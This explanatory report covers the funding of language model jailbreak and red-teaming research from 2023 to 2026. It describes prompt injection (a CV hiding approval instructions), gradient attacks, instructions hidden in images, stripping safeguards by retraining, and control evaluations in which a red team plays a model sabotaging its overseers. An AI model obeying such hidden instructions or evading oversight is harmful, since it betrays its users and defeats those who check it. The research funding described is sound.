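# Who Paid for Language Model Jailbreak and Red-Teaming Research, 2023 to 2026

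## What is language model attack research, and what does it cost?

Language model attack research is the search for inputs or procedures that make a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, break its developer's rules. The field also includes the benchmarks and contests that measure how often such attempts succeed. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters and monitoring. Attack researchers test how well these safeguards hold up against someone trying to defeat them.

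Philanthropic foundations, AI companies, governments, contest sponsors and venture investors funded this work between 2023 and 2026. Some worried mainly about misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm. Others worried about misalignment, where a model pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend.

### The basic terms

A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to get it to do something its developer tried to forbid. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes it as a "direct" attack because the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as a web page, and the model follows them.

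*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example of prompt injection. A recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may follow that instruction. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. If that is right, funding prompt injection research can reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

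Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose, usually with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. Vassilev and colleagues define it more broadly, as structured testing that often uses adversarial methods and that also looks for undesirable behaviour nobody provoked. A budget line for "red teaming" may therefore cover tests that involve no jailbreak, which makes spending on jailbreak research harder to track.

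Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. Researchers were already fooling spam filters in 2004, and around 2013 they found that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it.

### Holding the weights or renting access

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Some developers publish them, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately. Others withhold the weights and let customers use the model only through an interface that takes in text and returns text.

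A researcher who has a model's weights can mount a white-box attack. The main tool is the gradient, which measures how a small change in the input would shift the model's output. The researcher computes the gradient, uses it to choose a change to the input, and repeats. Each round requires only processor time, no company monitors the work, and the model stays the same from month to month. Assuming full knowledge of the model favors the attacker, but Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption as a way to test against the worst case.

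Through an interface the attack is black-box. The researcher sees only the replies, pays for every one of them, and depends on a company that can change the model at any time. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, complain that companies update closed models silently, so that nobody can be sure an old result still describes the current system. Repeating the experiment then means paying for the queries again. (Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which sells such a model.)

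Gradients help less with text than they did with images, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as extremely inefficient and close to random, which is one reason white-box work on language models uses so much computing power.

A group can cut costs by searching for attacks on an open-weight model it runs on its own machines, then paying a closed model's owner only for a final test. This can work because some attacks found on open-weight models also succeed on closed ones, as a well-known 2023 paper on adversarial suffixes showed. But the open model may be a poor stand-in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones. It also notes that bad actors can remove an open-weight model's safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples. Someone who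 can do that has little need for a jailbreak, so much of the value of jailbreaking open models must come from what researchers learn about other systems.

### What a project has to buy

Salaries are the largest cost of language model attack research. The next largest are graphics processors, the chips that train and run the models, and queries to closed models, which providers sell by the token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word).

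Many projects also need human attackers. As of early 2025, Rando and colleagues judged that skilled people still beat automated methods at finding the worst failures. As models improve, though, the same wages buy fewer discoveries. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes a project that trained a language model on the attacks people found against it. After the first rounds of training, the human labellers had more trouble finding new attacks.

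Someone must also decide whether each attack worked. The usual shortcut is to have a second language model judge the replies. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, and that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions, for example, would work. Grading dangerous answers carefully therefore requires hiring specialists.

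A contest organiser needs prize money. Permission to attack a model may be free, but it matters for closed models because a researcher who attacks one without the owner's consent risks losing their account.

### A worked budget

Suppose two graduate students spend six months on a paper that compares five known attack methods on one open-weight model and two closed ones.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funds grants that the advisory organisation Open Philanthropy recommends. In January 2023 it listed $114,000 for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students (*University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)*, 2023). The announcement does not give the period this covered. If it was one year, supporting both students for six months cost $57,000.

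The open-weight experiments run on eight Nvidia H100 processors for ten days, or 1,920 processor-hours. The cloud company Lambda listed these processors at $2.99 an hour each in January 2026.

On the closed models, the students try each of 200 forbidden requests ten times with each of the five methods, which makes 10,000 exchanges per model. Ten attempts is a reasonable minimum because Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports a success rate of about 50% for prompt injection when attackers get that many. Each exchange uses 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, including any hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. Sol also serves as the judge, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 200 for each of the 20,000 exchanges.

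| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two graduate students | 6 months | $114,000 a year for both | $57,000 |
| H100 processors | 1,920 hours | $2.99 an hour | $5,741 |
| GPT-6 Astra as target | 10m tokens in, 20m out | $10 and $50 per million | $1,100 |
| GPT-6 Sol as target | 10m tokens in, 20m out | $2 and $10 per million | $220 |
| GPT-6 Sol as judge | 40m tokens in, 4m out | $2 and $10 per million | $120 |
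| **Total** | | | **$64,181** |

The budget assumes that the university pays the supervisor, that the students write any manual attacks and spot-check the judge themselves, and that the model owners give permission for free. It leaves out prizes, travel, publication fees and the university's overhead charge.

Salaries make up nearly nine-tenths of the total and are also its least certain part. If the Santa Cruz money was meant to last two years, the students cost $28,500 and the whole paper about $36,000. Processor prices vary widely but matter less. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, found Amazon charging $5.97 an hour for reserved H100s, which would double the processor cost to about $11,500. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) gives a range with a top price of roughly $12.29 an hour, which would raise the processor cost to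 about $23,600. Prices also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* recorded a rise of almost 40% in the price of one-year H100 contracts between October 2025 and March 2026.

The number of attempts can push spending far over this budget. The students made ten attempts per request, but an automated search may need a thousand, and queries to the closed models and the judge would then cost $144,000, two and a half times the salaries. A search on downloaded weights also costs more as it grows, but the group can run it on machines it already owns or has on loan.

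### Forms of support

The simplest form of funding is a grant, which is money given for a stated piece of work without requiring repayment or a share of ownership. Funders often invite applications through a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that names the topics they will pay for. Some grants are for field-building, which means bringing more people and institutions into a research area, regardless of what any single project finds.

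A regrant is a grant an organisation makes with money from another funder. Money can also pass through an intermediary for a project chosen in advance. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended a $45,000 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, for a project led by Stephen Casper on training language models to resist attack. Adding the intermediary's income to the project's income counts the same dollars twice.

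Under a contract, the funder pays for specified work or costs. Open Philanthropy contracted with four researchers to reimburse $2,351 of technology costs for a study of robustness, and said in the announcement that it does not usually publish such agreements. Public grant lists therefore understate what foundations spend, by an amount outsiders cannot determine.

Prizes pay only for results, so losing entrants pay for their own work. In-kind support is help other than money, such as computing time, model credits or special access. It is hard to value because a company that donates the queries in the budget above, which have a list price of $1,440, may spend far less than that to answer them. Equity investment buys a share of a company in the hope of profit. A start-up that raises $10 million to sell protection against jailbreaks will spend only part of it on research, because it also needs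 salespeople and offices.

Three different sums can describe the same support. A commitment is money promised for a programme, an award is money assigned to a named recipient, and a disbursement is money paid out. If a foundation commits $5 million to robustness research and awards $330,000 of it to one laboratory, paid in equal annual instalments over three years, the laboratory gets $110,000 in the first year. Adding the three figures together would count the same money more than once, which is an easy mistake when each comes from a different press release.

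Award amounts can change after they are announced. Open Philanthropy's grant for Aditi Raghunathan's postdoctoral research at UC Berkeley is listed at $87,829, with a note that the amount was updated in July 2023.

### Who was paying before 2023

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was already paying for robustness research when chatbots became popular. It had earlier given Stanford $100,000 for work by Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr. In explaining that gift, Open Philanthropy said that security research tests how a model performs in the worst case, and that this was a promising way to ensure that models are "doing the right thing" in a way that generalises. The explanation did not mention stopping criminals.

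Several university grants followed in 2021 and 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended $330,000 over three years for David Wagner at UC Berkeley, to support research "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety". It used the same words to announce $330,792 for Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford and, in *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research*, $265,000 for Cihang Xie. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* (2021) uses nearly the same words but adds generalisation to unfamiliar data.

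Open Philanthropy described its $343,235 award for Aditi Raghunathan, by then a professor at Carnegie Mellon, as support for research on adversarial examples, and mentioned AI safety only in the name of the programme. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Research on Adversarial Examples* (2026) dates the award to July 2022. The omission probably means little, since Open Philanthropy did use the phrase "AI safety" when describing its support for Zico Kolter at the same university.

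| University | Lead researcher | Award | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Aleksander Madry | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Washington | Ludwig Schmidt | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| University of Tübingen | Wieland Brendel | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Aditi Raghunathan | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
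| UC Berkeley | David Wagner | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley | Dawn Song | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Southern California | Robin Jia | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| University of Tübingen | Matthias Hein | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Santa Cruz | Cihang Xie | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |

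These eleven awards total about $5.3 million, with more than a quarter awarded to MIT. The figures are for awards, not payments. Most of the awards ran for three years, so grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2021 could still have been supporting students in 2023 and 2024.

The problem these grants addressed changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Robustness researchers had mostly studied image classifiers, where the attacker could alter a picture only within fixed limits and a wrong label was plainly a failure. With ChatGPT, millions of people could type whatever they liked into a general-purpose system, and an attack succeeded if it produced a "harmful" answer, a term that Rando and colleagues say has no formal definition in the field. Vassilev and colleagues included "misuse enablement" as a category of attack in their taxonomy for generative AI, but not in their taxonomy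 for older systems. Research also grew quickly. Vassilev reported that a search of the preprint server arXiv found more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning of all kinds between 2021 and July 2024. The companies with the strongest models sold access but kept the weights private, so a university grant alone no longer let a researcher study the internals of those models.

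## What did philanthropic safety funders pay for?

Open Philanthropy was by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research between 2023 and 2026, but attack research was a small part of what it funded. Its technical safety grants grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The grants with a known recipient and amount, and a stated purpose of attacking language models or defending them against attack, total only about $666,000. The true figure is higher because some recipients announced grants without giving the amount, and FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, used part of a $12 million grant to fund other people's jailbreak and red-teaming projects.

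### The 2023 call for agent benchmarks

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy opened two requests for proposals about what systems built from language models could do. The larger one funded benchmarks for language model agents, which are programs that let a model carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Open Philanthropy offered $300,000 to $3 million per project, including the cost of model queries and computing, and closed the call in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants. The smaller call, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, closed in May 2024 after funding $2 million in grants.

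Open Philanthropy wanted to know how well an agent does a job when it doesn't refuse, so it ruled out tests of whether agents withstand jailbreaks or prompt injections. It gave HarmBench, a well-known benchmark of attacks on models, as an example of what it would not fund. The slides for its introductory webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, listed jailbreak tests as out of scope for both requests for proposals. Some researchers had argued that a fair test of real-world ability must include robustness, because companies can't sell agents that are easy to hijack. Open Philanthropy found this argument plausible but kept the exclusion.

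One project about attacks still qualified because the agent was the attacker. Open Philanthropy recommended $130,000, less than half the advertised minimum, to ETH Zurich for a benchmark of whether agents can design and carry out attacks that beat defences described in academic papers. A high score would mean that an AI system can do part of an attack researcher's job. Florian Tramèr, whose doctoral work at Stanford Open Philanthropy had supported, led the project.

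Benchmarks of hacking ability received far more. Open Philanthropy awarded Stanford $2,937,000 for one and New York University $2,077,350 for another. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* and *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* give the amounts for two non-security projects from the same call.

| Recipient | Ability the benchmark measures | Award |
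|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Hacking | $2,937,000 |
| New York University | Hacking | $2,077,350 |
| Center for Open Science | Scientific research | $1,700,000 |
| Algorithmic Research Group | Speeding up AI research | $1,052,500 |
| Princeton | Software engineering | $1,045,620 |
| Carnegie Mellon | Office work on the web | $547,452 |
| ETH Zurich | Attacking published defences | $130,000 |

Stanford and New York University together received a fifth of the call's $25 million, nearly 39 times as much as ETH Zurich received. Open Philanthropy also recommended $400,000 to Straumli for a benchmark of offensive hacking by agents. A hacking benchmark tests whether a model can break into computer systems, which affects how much damage it could do, but not whether a user can jailbreak the model into trying. Counting these grants as jailbreak research because they concern "AI security" would make the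 total many times too high.

### The complaint about paying agent builders

In July 2024 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose readers include many people who work in AI safety, objected to two of the grants. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, defun (2024) pointed out that the money had gone to professors who were themselves developing agents. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the Princeton project, described his goal as building intelligent agents. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, had co-founded All Hands AI, a company developing an open-source agent that writes software. According to Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks*, Neubig's grant was for measuring how well models do the web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants, which is close to what a company like All Hands AI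 would want to know.

Open Philanthropy had expected this kind of objection. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) reports a survey that Ajeya Cotra, who led the calls, carried out beforehand. She told respondents that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought the benefits outweighed that harm because, if powerful AI was close, good measurements would convince people of it, and regulators or companies could tie precautions to what models could do.

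Cotra sent the survey to 47 senior people working on existential risk from AI, and 30 replied. Eleven were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Nate Soares, one of the four, doubted that anyone had a workable plan for responding once dangerous abilities appeared, a step her argument depended on. He also thought that tests might give false comfort. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but said his support depended on how much agent development the money paid for. He would have opposed a $5 million training run but thought runs under about $1 million were probably fine.

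The survey is good evidence that Open Philanthropy wasn't acting against the prevailing view among its peers. It is weaker evidence about the disputed grants, since Cotra chose whom to ask and asked them before there were any recipients. She did deal with one conflict of interest in advance. Her husband, Paul Christiano, ran the parent organisation of ARC Evals, so the group could not apply, even though she cited its work as a model for the call.

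The rules of the call also address part of the complaint. Open Philanthropy refused projects whose main purpose was to build a better agent, though it accepted that a team might improve one while producing baseline scores. Max Nadeau, who helped run the call, said at the webinar that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement. But even under these rules, a grant could still free a professor's other money and time for agent development.

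One commenter on the forum argued that this problem affects benchmarks less than most research, because a funder can easily see whether it got the benchmark it paid for. The commenter was still mildly sceptical and expected most such projects to disappoint. defun also questioned the price, noting that the research group Epoch AI was offering about $100,000 for a six-month contract to lead a mathematics benchmark. The commenter thought the two grants looked high relative to the salaries involved but ordinary for academic funding.

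The complaint was right about who received the money, but it didn't show that either grant had sped up agent development. Neither grant was for attack research. But the worry does apply to the ETH Zurich benchmark, because a public score for breaking defences gives a target to developers who want an agent that is good at breaking them.

### The 2025 technical safety call

Open Philanthropy welcomed jailbreak proposals in its next large call. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) it planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. It listed 21 research areas in five clusters:

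- adversarial machine learning
- sophisticated misbehaviour in language models
- model transparency
- trust from first principles
- alternative approaches to reducing AI risk

Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites. Half of those were in the adversarial cluster.

| Area in the adversarial cluster | What applicants would study | Favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment | Inputs that lead a model to pursue goals its developer tried to forbid | Yes |
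| Control evaluations | Whether oversight catches a model that is trying to sabotage its developer | Yes |
| Backdoors and other stress tests | Whether anyone can find or remove bad behaviour deliberately hidden in a model | Yes |
| Alternatives to adversarial training | New ways to make a model keep its rules in the worst case | Yes |
| Robust unlearning | Erasing dangerous knowledge so that even someone with the weights can't recover it | No |

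One area in the transparency cluster also covered attacks that use knowledge of a model's internals to find inputs that make it fail.

The typical jailbreak paper was a poor fit even for the area with "jailbreaks" in its name. Open Philanthropy's detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), required "competent" violations, in which a model works towards a forbidden goal over several steps or across different situations, so getting a chatbot to answer one forbidden question would not normally be enough. Open Philanthropy reasoned that developers would fix clumsy failures anyway as they made their models more capable.

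It also gave more weight to inputs that set off bad behaviour by accident than to inputs an attacker had written to cause it. It favoured tests of rules that developers had trained into a model over tests of rules supplied in the prompt, which put most prompt injection research at a disadvantage. A proposal about deliberate attacks could still succeed. One suggested project was to build harder and more realistic tasks in the style of AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and measure again how often attackers succeed.

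Another area was control evaluations, in which a red team plays an untrustworthy model and must complete an act of sabotage before the overseers catch it. Open Philanthropy noted that this makes defence much easier than preventing jailbreaks. For alternatives to adversarial training, it accepted only methods that improve the model itself, so proposals for filters or monitoring around the model were ineligible in that area.

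To apply under Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), researchers first sent a 300-word expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within two weeks. If it was interested, it asked for a research plan, timeline and budget. A short video call was usually enough to decide on a small grant, while larger ones needed more discussion. Open Philanthropy originally aimed to decide within about two months of the application, but later changed this to two months from receiving the full proposal. The deadline was April 15, 2025, but the form stayed open until July 15, mainly for applicants whom Open Philanthropy had asked to revise their ideas.

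Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from model queries to the launch of a new research organisation. Open Philanthropy expected to decide fastest on some of the requests that covered only research expenses. The two-student jailbreak paper, estimated earlier to cost $64,181, would have fallen near the bottom of that range.

### What the 2025 call led to

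Coefficient Giving's technical safety funding reached $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) attributes this partly to the call. The total also includes general support for research organisations, provided outside the call. Coefficient Giving doesn't separate the call's awards from the rest or break them down by research area, so its figures don't show what share went to jailbreak work.

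As a rough guide to scale, if Open Philanthropy had divided the planned $40 million equally among the 21 areas, the five adversarial areas would have received $9.5 million in total and the jailbreak area $1.9 million. The actual amounts could be much higher, because Open Philanthropy favoured four of the five and had more money available, or lower if it received few good proposals.

The known recipients show that the call's labels only loosely match attack research. Ohio State University's *TDAI Faculty Member, Huan Sun, Attracts Funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025) announced two grants from the call. One was for studying agents that operate a computer and act against their user's intentions even when the input is harmless. Open Philanthropy had said it preferred work on this kind of accidental misbehaviour, which involves no attacker.

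Two later awards to Oxford are closer to attack research, although the university didn't say whether they came from the call. The University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety* describes a project, running from March 2026 to July 2027, to improve latent adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, researchers search for text that makes a model misbehave and then train the model on it. In latent adversarial training, they instead alter the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and train it to behave well despite the change.

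Some of the altered states used in this method could never arise from real text, and training on them can make a model less useful and too quick to refuse. Li and Gal plan to restrict the training to states that a real input could produce. Open Philanthropy had asked for work on this problem in its 2025 guide, which suggests a connection with the call but doesn't prove one.

The second Oxford project, led by Adel Bibi and Philip Torr, studies instructions hidden in ordinary-looking images that an agent might find on a website. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems* gives no amount, but says a significant part of the money will pay for queries to leading closed models. Alasdair Paren, who also works on the project, said image attacks developed on one model rarely work on another, which for now makes them largely impractical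 against closed systems. The team wants to find out whether better methods would overcome this, in which case agents that browse the web are less safe from hidden images than they appear.

The biggest constraint on the programme was staff. Late in 2025 it had three grantmakers, or roughly one for every $50 million it awarded that year. Coefficient Giving said in a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), that it had to triage promising proposals aggressively and might reopen the call if it could hire more people. Jake Mendel, one of the three grantmakers, wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that he spent most of his time attracting better proposals, for example by pitching research agendas to promising researchers.

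A few people's knowledge therefore strongly influenced which topics got money. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the call that its list of areas leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew. A shortage of jailbreak grants might reflect a judgement that other work matters more, but it might also reflect the evaluators' own expertise.

### Small grants and regrants

Open Philanthropy also made small grants for attack research outside its large calls. Good Ventures lists $20,000 to ETH Zurich for a project by Xin Chen and Tramèr that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to generate prompt injections against agents. If Open Philanthropy's grant for students at Santa Cruz covered a year, $20,000 would support one graduate student for about four months at the same rate. Open Philanthropy also spent $100,000 on an AI red-teaming bootcamp at UC Berkeley, which is field-building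 rather than research, and $20,000 on prizes in the safety category of a hackathon.

| Recipient | Purpose | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Li and Gal) | Latent adversarial training | $371,000 |
| ETH Zurich (Tramèr) | Benchmark of agents that attack published defences | $130,000 |
| UC Berkeley | Red-teaming bootcamp | $100,000 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (Casper) | Latent adversarial training | $45,000 |
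| ETH Zurich (Chen and Tramèr) | Generating prompt injections | $20,000 |
| **Total** | | **$666,000** |

This total leaves out the hackathon prizes, the general robustness grants from before the 2023 call, and awards without a published amount. A single grant that began in 2026 makes up more than half of the total. Stanford's hacking benchmark cost more than four times as much as everything in the table combined.

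Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $12 million to pass on to academics and independent researchers. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record can receive money, because FAR.AI lacks the staff to evaluate more candidates. This favours people whom established researchers already know, though FAR.AI plans to open public calls.

Three of the four recipients FAR.AI names work on attacks or defences:

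- Wenbo Guo at UC Santa Barbara is building automated red-teaming systems, including agents that write adversarial prompts.
- Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland is developing ways to protect a model's training against jailbreaks and against later retraining that strips out its safeguards.
- Tramèr is studying prompt injection together with data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from), model theft and checks on whether a model's answers are consistent.

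The fourth, Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley, is working to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems, such as those that play chess and Go.

FAR.AI doesn't list the individual amounts. If the three attack-related projects together received just a tenth of the $12 million, their $1.2 million would be nearly twice the total in the table. Tramèr's group has received Open Philanthropy money through the benchmark call, a small direct grant and a regrant. Someone searching Open Philanthropy's own grant list would miss the regrant.

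General support is even harder to assign to a topic. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists a separate September 2025 award of $28,675,000 over three years to expand FAR.AI's research team and start a fellowship and a governance team. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces the group's funding commitments from 2025 and names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. The September award probably accounts for most of that $30 million.

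Palisade Research, which studies hacking, deception and the misuse of current AI systems, received $2,123,463 in general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*. Some of the money may have paid for attack research, but the grant didn't require that.

### Schmidt Sciences and the smaller funds

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, put $10 million into an AI safety programme that made 27 grants in 2025. The grants averaged about $370,000, close to what Open Philanthropy paid in 2021 and 2022 for a three-year university robustness project.

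Huan Sun of Ohio State, who won two grants from Open Philanthropy's call, also received one of these Schmidt Sciences grants. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) describes the project as defending agents that operate a computer against adversarial attacks, whereas Open Philanthropy paid Sun to study similar agents that go wrong with no attacker present. Schmidt Sciences' *Huan Sun* cites the team's earlier research on attacking language models and web agents as a strong foundation for the project.

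Schmidt Sciences has since renamed the programme from AI Safety Science to Science of Trustworthy AI. Its current research agenda focuses on misalignment and includes adversarial situations among those where existing training methods fail. A jailbreak researcher could probably still apply, but would need to explain what the attack shows about how training works.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the best available overview of the other funders, but its compiler warns that many of the numbers are guesses and that some money may appear under more than one funder. All of the amounts cover AI safety as a whole.

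| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and made 89 grants in 2025. Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, off-switches and limits on AI development. Jailbreak research is not among them, although the fund's support for FAR.AI may have indirectly paid for some of this research.

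The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, which is a good size for a small jailbreak study. The bulletin puts its giving at only about $3 million, but that figure is uncertain because the fund has not published a payout report for a long time. There is no breakdown by topic for either fund, so the amount they spent on attack research is unknown.

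### Larger and faster grants in 2026

Coefficient Giving expanded again in 2026. It reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it had committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025 and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million. The $351 million for 2025 is more than double the $157 million in the chief executive's letter because it covers more kinds of work.

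Coefficient Giving also simplified its approvals, so a typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It is also using a new programme, Project Tailwind, to look for people who want to start ambitious safety organisations.

Researchers who want money specifically for red teaming can apply elsewhere, such as to Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, which lists automated red-teaming among the security technologies it supports. Coefficient Giving's largest new awards went to organisations with broader aims. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving, and its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped develop control evaluations. Redwood's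 red teams attack oversight systems by acting as a disloyal model, so some of that money will fund attack research, although no grant title mentions jailbreaks.

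## What did the AI companies' pooled AI Safety Fund pay for?

The AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies and several philanthropists set up in 2023, funded more tests of what models can do than attempts to break their safeguards. Two of the 11 projects in its second round are clearly attack research. Together they probably received about $900,000, more than the $666,000 in Open Philanthropy grants identified earlier.

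### Who put in the money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the fund in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial commitments at more than $10 million and named four philanthropic contributors: Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, and the McGovern and Packard foundations. The Forum later listed Schmidt Sciences instead of Eric Schmidt.

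No contributor's share is public. Even if the four companies had supplied the whole $10 million, they would have paid an average of $2.5 million each. The Packard Foundation had not formally committed its money at the launch, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), though the Forum has since named it as a supporter. OpenAI also expected other partners to contribute. Two years later the Forum still put the total at over $10 million, which suggests that little new money arrived. Open Philanthropy gave roughly four times that amount to technical safety research in 2024 alone.

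Earlier in 2023, the companies had pledged at the White House to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The Frontier Model Forum called the fund an important part of fulfilling that pledge and said the fund's "primary focus" would be new evaluations and red-teaming techniques for potentially dangerous capabilities.

That promise covered more than attacks on safeguards. The Forum defined red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure, so testing whether a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus would count as red teaming.

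### The invited grants of 2024

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first, with support from an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. The Frontier Model Forum announced the first round of grants in April 2024, in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The grants were for new ways to evaluate advanced models, including red teaming and benchmarks, and only researchers whom the fund approached could receive them. The fund planned to name the recipients in July and published an update on its grantmaking in November.

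Two projects were complete by June 2025, before the Forum had announced any second-round recipients, so they almost certainly came from this first round. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes both:

- SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, built the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions with text and images about solving practical problems in virus research.
- Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts covering the steps by which someone might develop a bacterial weapon.

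SecureBio's project is a capability test. The Nemesys prompts also mainly test which kinds of dangerous help a model can give, although a jailbreak researcher could use them as a ready-made set of forbidden requests. Neither project set out to find ways around safeguards.

The Forum was also paying for a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. Novices would attempt a biological procedure using either an AI model or only the internet. The study would measure how much difference the model made, so it was another capability test.

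### The calls for proposals

The fund opened its second round to all eligible researchers through three calls in late 2024. The last column below gives the number of suggested topics on defences against people trying to defeat a model's safeguards or recover knowledge the developer had removed from it.

| Call | Opened | Deadline | Budget per project | Topics on resisting attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
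| Biosecurity | November 18, 2024 | January 20, 2025 | $350,000 to $600,000 | 2 of 6 |
| Cybersecurity | November 18, 2024 | January 20, 2025 | $350,000 to $600,000 | 0 of 4 |
| Agents and synthetic content | December 16, 2024 | January 31, 2025 | Up to $500,000 | 0 of 5 |

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity invited proposals for removing dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that neither clever prompts nor retraining would bring it back. It also invited proposals for giving open-weight models safeguards that users could not easily remove. A third topic included red teaming, but the aim there was to measure whether a model could help someone conceal work on a biological weapon.

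The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity covered how well models find and exploit software flaws, and how much they help human hackers. The fund's *RFP* (2024) on agents focused on identifying and overseeing them. It included detecting signs that someone had compromised an agent, but did not mention prompt injection. It also covered watermarks that survive attempts to remove them, which is adversarial work, though the attacker defeats a label on the content rather than a model's rules.

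Applicants could propose other topics, so these lists did not exclude jailbreak research. The $350,000 minimum budget was a bigger obstacle for small groups. It was more than five times the estimated cost of the two-student jailbreak paper, and the fund wanted the work finished within a year. These terms suit an organisation that already has staff better than a professor who must first recruit students.

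Applicants to the AI Safety Fund had to explain how they would handle sensitive findings, including unexpected ones. Evaluators preferred openly licensed results but accepted restrictions if publication could cause harm.

### Where the second round went

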